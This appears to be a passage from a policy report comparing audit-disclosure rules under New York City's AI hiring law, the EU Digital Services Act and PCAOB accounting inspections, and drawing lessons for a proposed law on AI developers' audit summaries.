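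The city's own checks were also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

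The department had taken those 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt for a consulting firm that sells these audits. Every company on the lists had already published an audit, so the department's review could not have caught an employer that had not published one.

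The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the law makes such evidence very hard to collect. Enforcement may get tougher under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its targets.

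Neither study could measure whether the law had reduced discrimination, but one employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using such software for New York jobs because of the law. Connecticut has since borrowed parts of the New York approach but left out the compulsory audits. Employers there will instead have to give applicants and employees written notice from October 2027, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

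The law lets employers decide whether it covers them, and this rule did more than any other to make publication uninformative. The EU AI Act addresses a similar problem by requiring providers to register even listed products they consider exempt.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it clearer who has to publish, because the European Commission designates and publicly names the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year (Article 37) and publish the report within three months of receiving it (Article 42). It may remove confidential information and details that would weaken security, but it must send regulators the complete report and explain the removals.

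The Act also specifies what an audit report must contain. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the list, which includes the main findings and an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific fixes and a timetable for them.

The first 19 audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) came out in November and December 2024. Auditors had checked the services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. KPMG's *Regulation to reality* counts 18 negative results, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits* (2026) names Wikipedia as the exception. In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

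An overall audit opinion is not much use for comparing companies when nearly all of them get a negative one. One failed obligation is generally enough to make the opinion negative, so a small lapse and a serious one can lead to the same result.

Readers learn more from the grades for individual obligations. The report that Google (2025) published on its app store grades each obligation separately and marks the partial failures that Google has since corrected. A reader can look up one obligation and see whether Google met it. X (2025) published an 86-page report that describes the auditor's tests and their results.

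Auditors had much more trouble with Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children. Of the Act's duties, these are the closest to a frontier AI framework. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), an analysis of all 19 first-round reports, found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. An auditor could therefore give a positive opinion without judging whether the countermeasures worked.

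Most opinions on these two articles were positive, some with comments, and only X received any negative ones. For four providers under investigation by the Commission, the auditors issued a disclaimer, meaning they gave no opinion. KPMG found that all seven services under formal investigation had received disclaimers on some obligations. Auditors may understandably not want to anticipate a regulator's decision, but the disclaimers left the public without an independent judgment on some of the companies that the Commission most suspected of breaking the law.

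Platforms sometimes set the standards they were audited against. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes auditors for their reluctance to interpret the law, but finds it useful that the reports disclosed the platforms' benchmarks. Readers could then see what a platform had counted as compliance. Critics have long considered the figures in platforms' transparency reports unreliable. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) studied how auditors had checked those figures and found significant problems with the checks as well.

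Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* calls the audits and the accompanying risk assessments the most comprehensive and independent analysis of these platforms so far. The DSA Observatory post on the audits' shortcomings, however, says that five structural problems, including unjustified gaps in what the auditors covered, severely limit how useful the reports are.

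Platforms also choose their own auditors. X used a different auditor for the second round after the first one had criticized it. The Act would have let X look for a more lenient auditor, though the change alone doesn't show that it wanted one.

Nobody seems to have counted how much the platforms removed from the published reports. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of how auditors examined the recommendation algorithms of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, used the non-confidential versions because only those are public. Without comparing them with the complete reports, outsiders can't tell whether the missing passages would change their view of a platform.

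Each platform publishes its own report, and DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* directs readers to a combined list kept by Tremau, a private company. But because the Commission's list of designated services is public, anyone can see which reports are missing. KPMG, for example, reported that Temu and XNXX had not published an audit by December 2025. Nobody could make a similar list of missing audits in New York.

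### Inspections of accounting firms

Public companies in the United States hire accounting firms to audit their financial statements. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, a regulator called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected those firms. Its staff choose which audits to examine, and they write the inspection reports themselves.

The PCAOB immediately publishes Part I of an inspection report, which describes failures in particular audits, usually without naming the client. Part II criticizes the firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises its staff. According to PCAOB's *Remediation*, the board publishes these criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. A firm that disagrees can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for a review before publication, according to PCAOB's *Board Statement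 Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*.

The delay is meant to give firms a reason to fix the problem, since the criticism stays secret if they do. It also avoids damaging a firm's reputation over a weakness it is about to correct. A similar delay could suit criticism of an AI developer's security, since publishing a weakness before it is fixed could help a thief.

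However, the public can wait much longer than a year, because the board has to judge the firm's response after the 12 months end, and the two sides may negotiate over it. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reports that in February 2025 the board published criticism from Deloitte's 2021 inspection. For both Deloitte and Grant Thornton, it was the fourth time in a row that the board had found fault with some aspects of their controls. The threat of publication was evidently not enough to make either firm fix everything in time.

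An investor who sees no criticism in Part II also can't tell whether the inspectors found nothing, the firm fixed the problem, or the board is still deciding. Even when criticism appears, the board describes it as a judgment on the firm's efforts over one year, not on the firm's general quality.

It is hard to tell whether the private year improves audits. The closest published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the accounting firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho (2025), in *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*, gives these figures:

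| Inspection year | Audits with too little evidence |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% |
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

The rate rose for three years and then fell, but the 12-month rule applied throughout, so these figures can't isolate the rule's effect. NACD, an association of company directors, points out that inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the figures don't describe ordinary audits either.

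The largest firms did much better in the 2025 inspections. At BDO, for example, the number of deficient audits fell from 18 of 30 to 10 of 29, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the odds at 1 in 14,000 that the improvement at the four biggest firms was due to chance. The cause could be better auditing, a change in inspection methods or a softer regulator. Outsiders can debate the cause because the PCAOB has published comparable results for years.

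### The rules that decided what outsiders learned

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | Accounting inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides whether the duty applies** | The employer | The Commission, based on user numbers | The law, which covers firms that audit public companies |
| **Who chooses the examiner** | The employer | The platform | The regulator, which uses its own staff |
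| **Standard** | A set calculation with no minimum result | Legal duties, sometimes with the platform's own benchmarks | Professional standards for audits and quality controls |
| **Common format** | No | Required contents, but the detail varies | Yes |
| **Official archive of reports** | No | No | Yes |
| **If nothing appears** | The employer may be exempt or breaking the law | The platform has not published its report | For quality controls, there may be no criticism, a successful fix or an unfinished review |

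These schemes differ in too many ways to attribute all their results to a single rule. The evidence is strongest on who decides whether the duty applies. Of the 26 New York employers that replied, 23 said they were exempt, and nobody could check their claims. Researchers in New York also saw reports disappear, which is direct evidence for the value of an archive.

Auditors plausibly go easier on companies that can replace them, but none of these cases tests this. A test would compare auditors whom companies chose with auditors whom an official assigned to similar companies. In New York, one public body found one problem and another found 17, but that gap is better evidence of how carefully each body looked than of how auditors are affected by who pays them.

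The FRONTIER Act's numerical tests would leave AI developers less discretion than New York employers have, and its public list of large developers would make a missing audit summary easier to notice. But the summaries would stay on the developers' own websites, where a new summary could replace the old one, as happened in New York.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcement agency before they use the software, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place and a standard format. This would stop reports from disappearing and make them easier to compare. It would not reveal which employers had wrongly decided they were exempt, unless those employers also had to file a short statement of their reasons.
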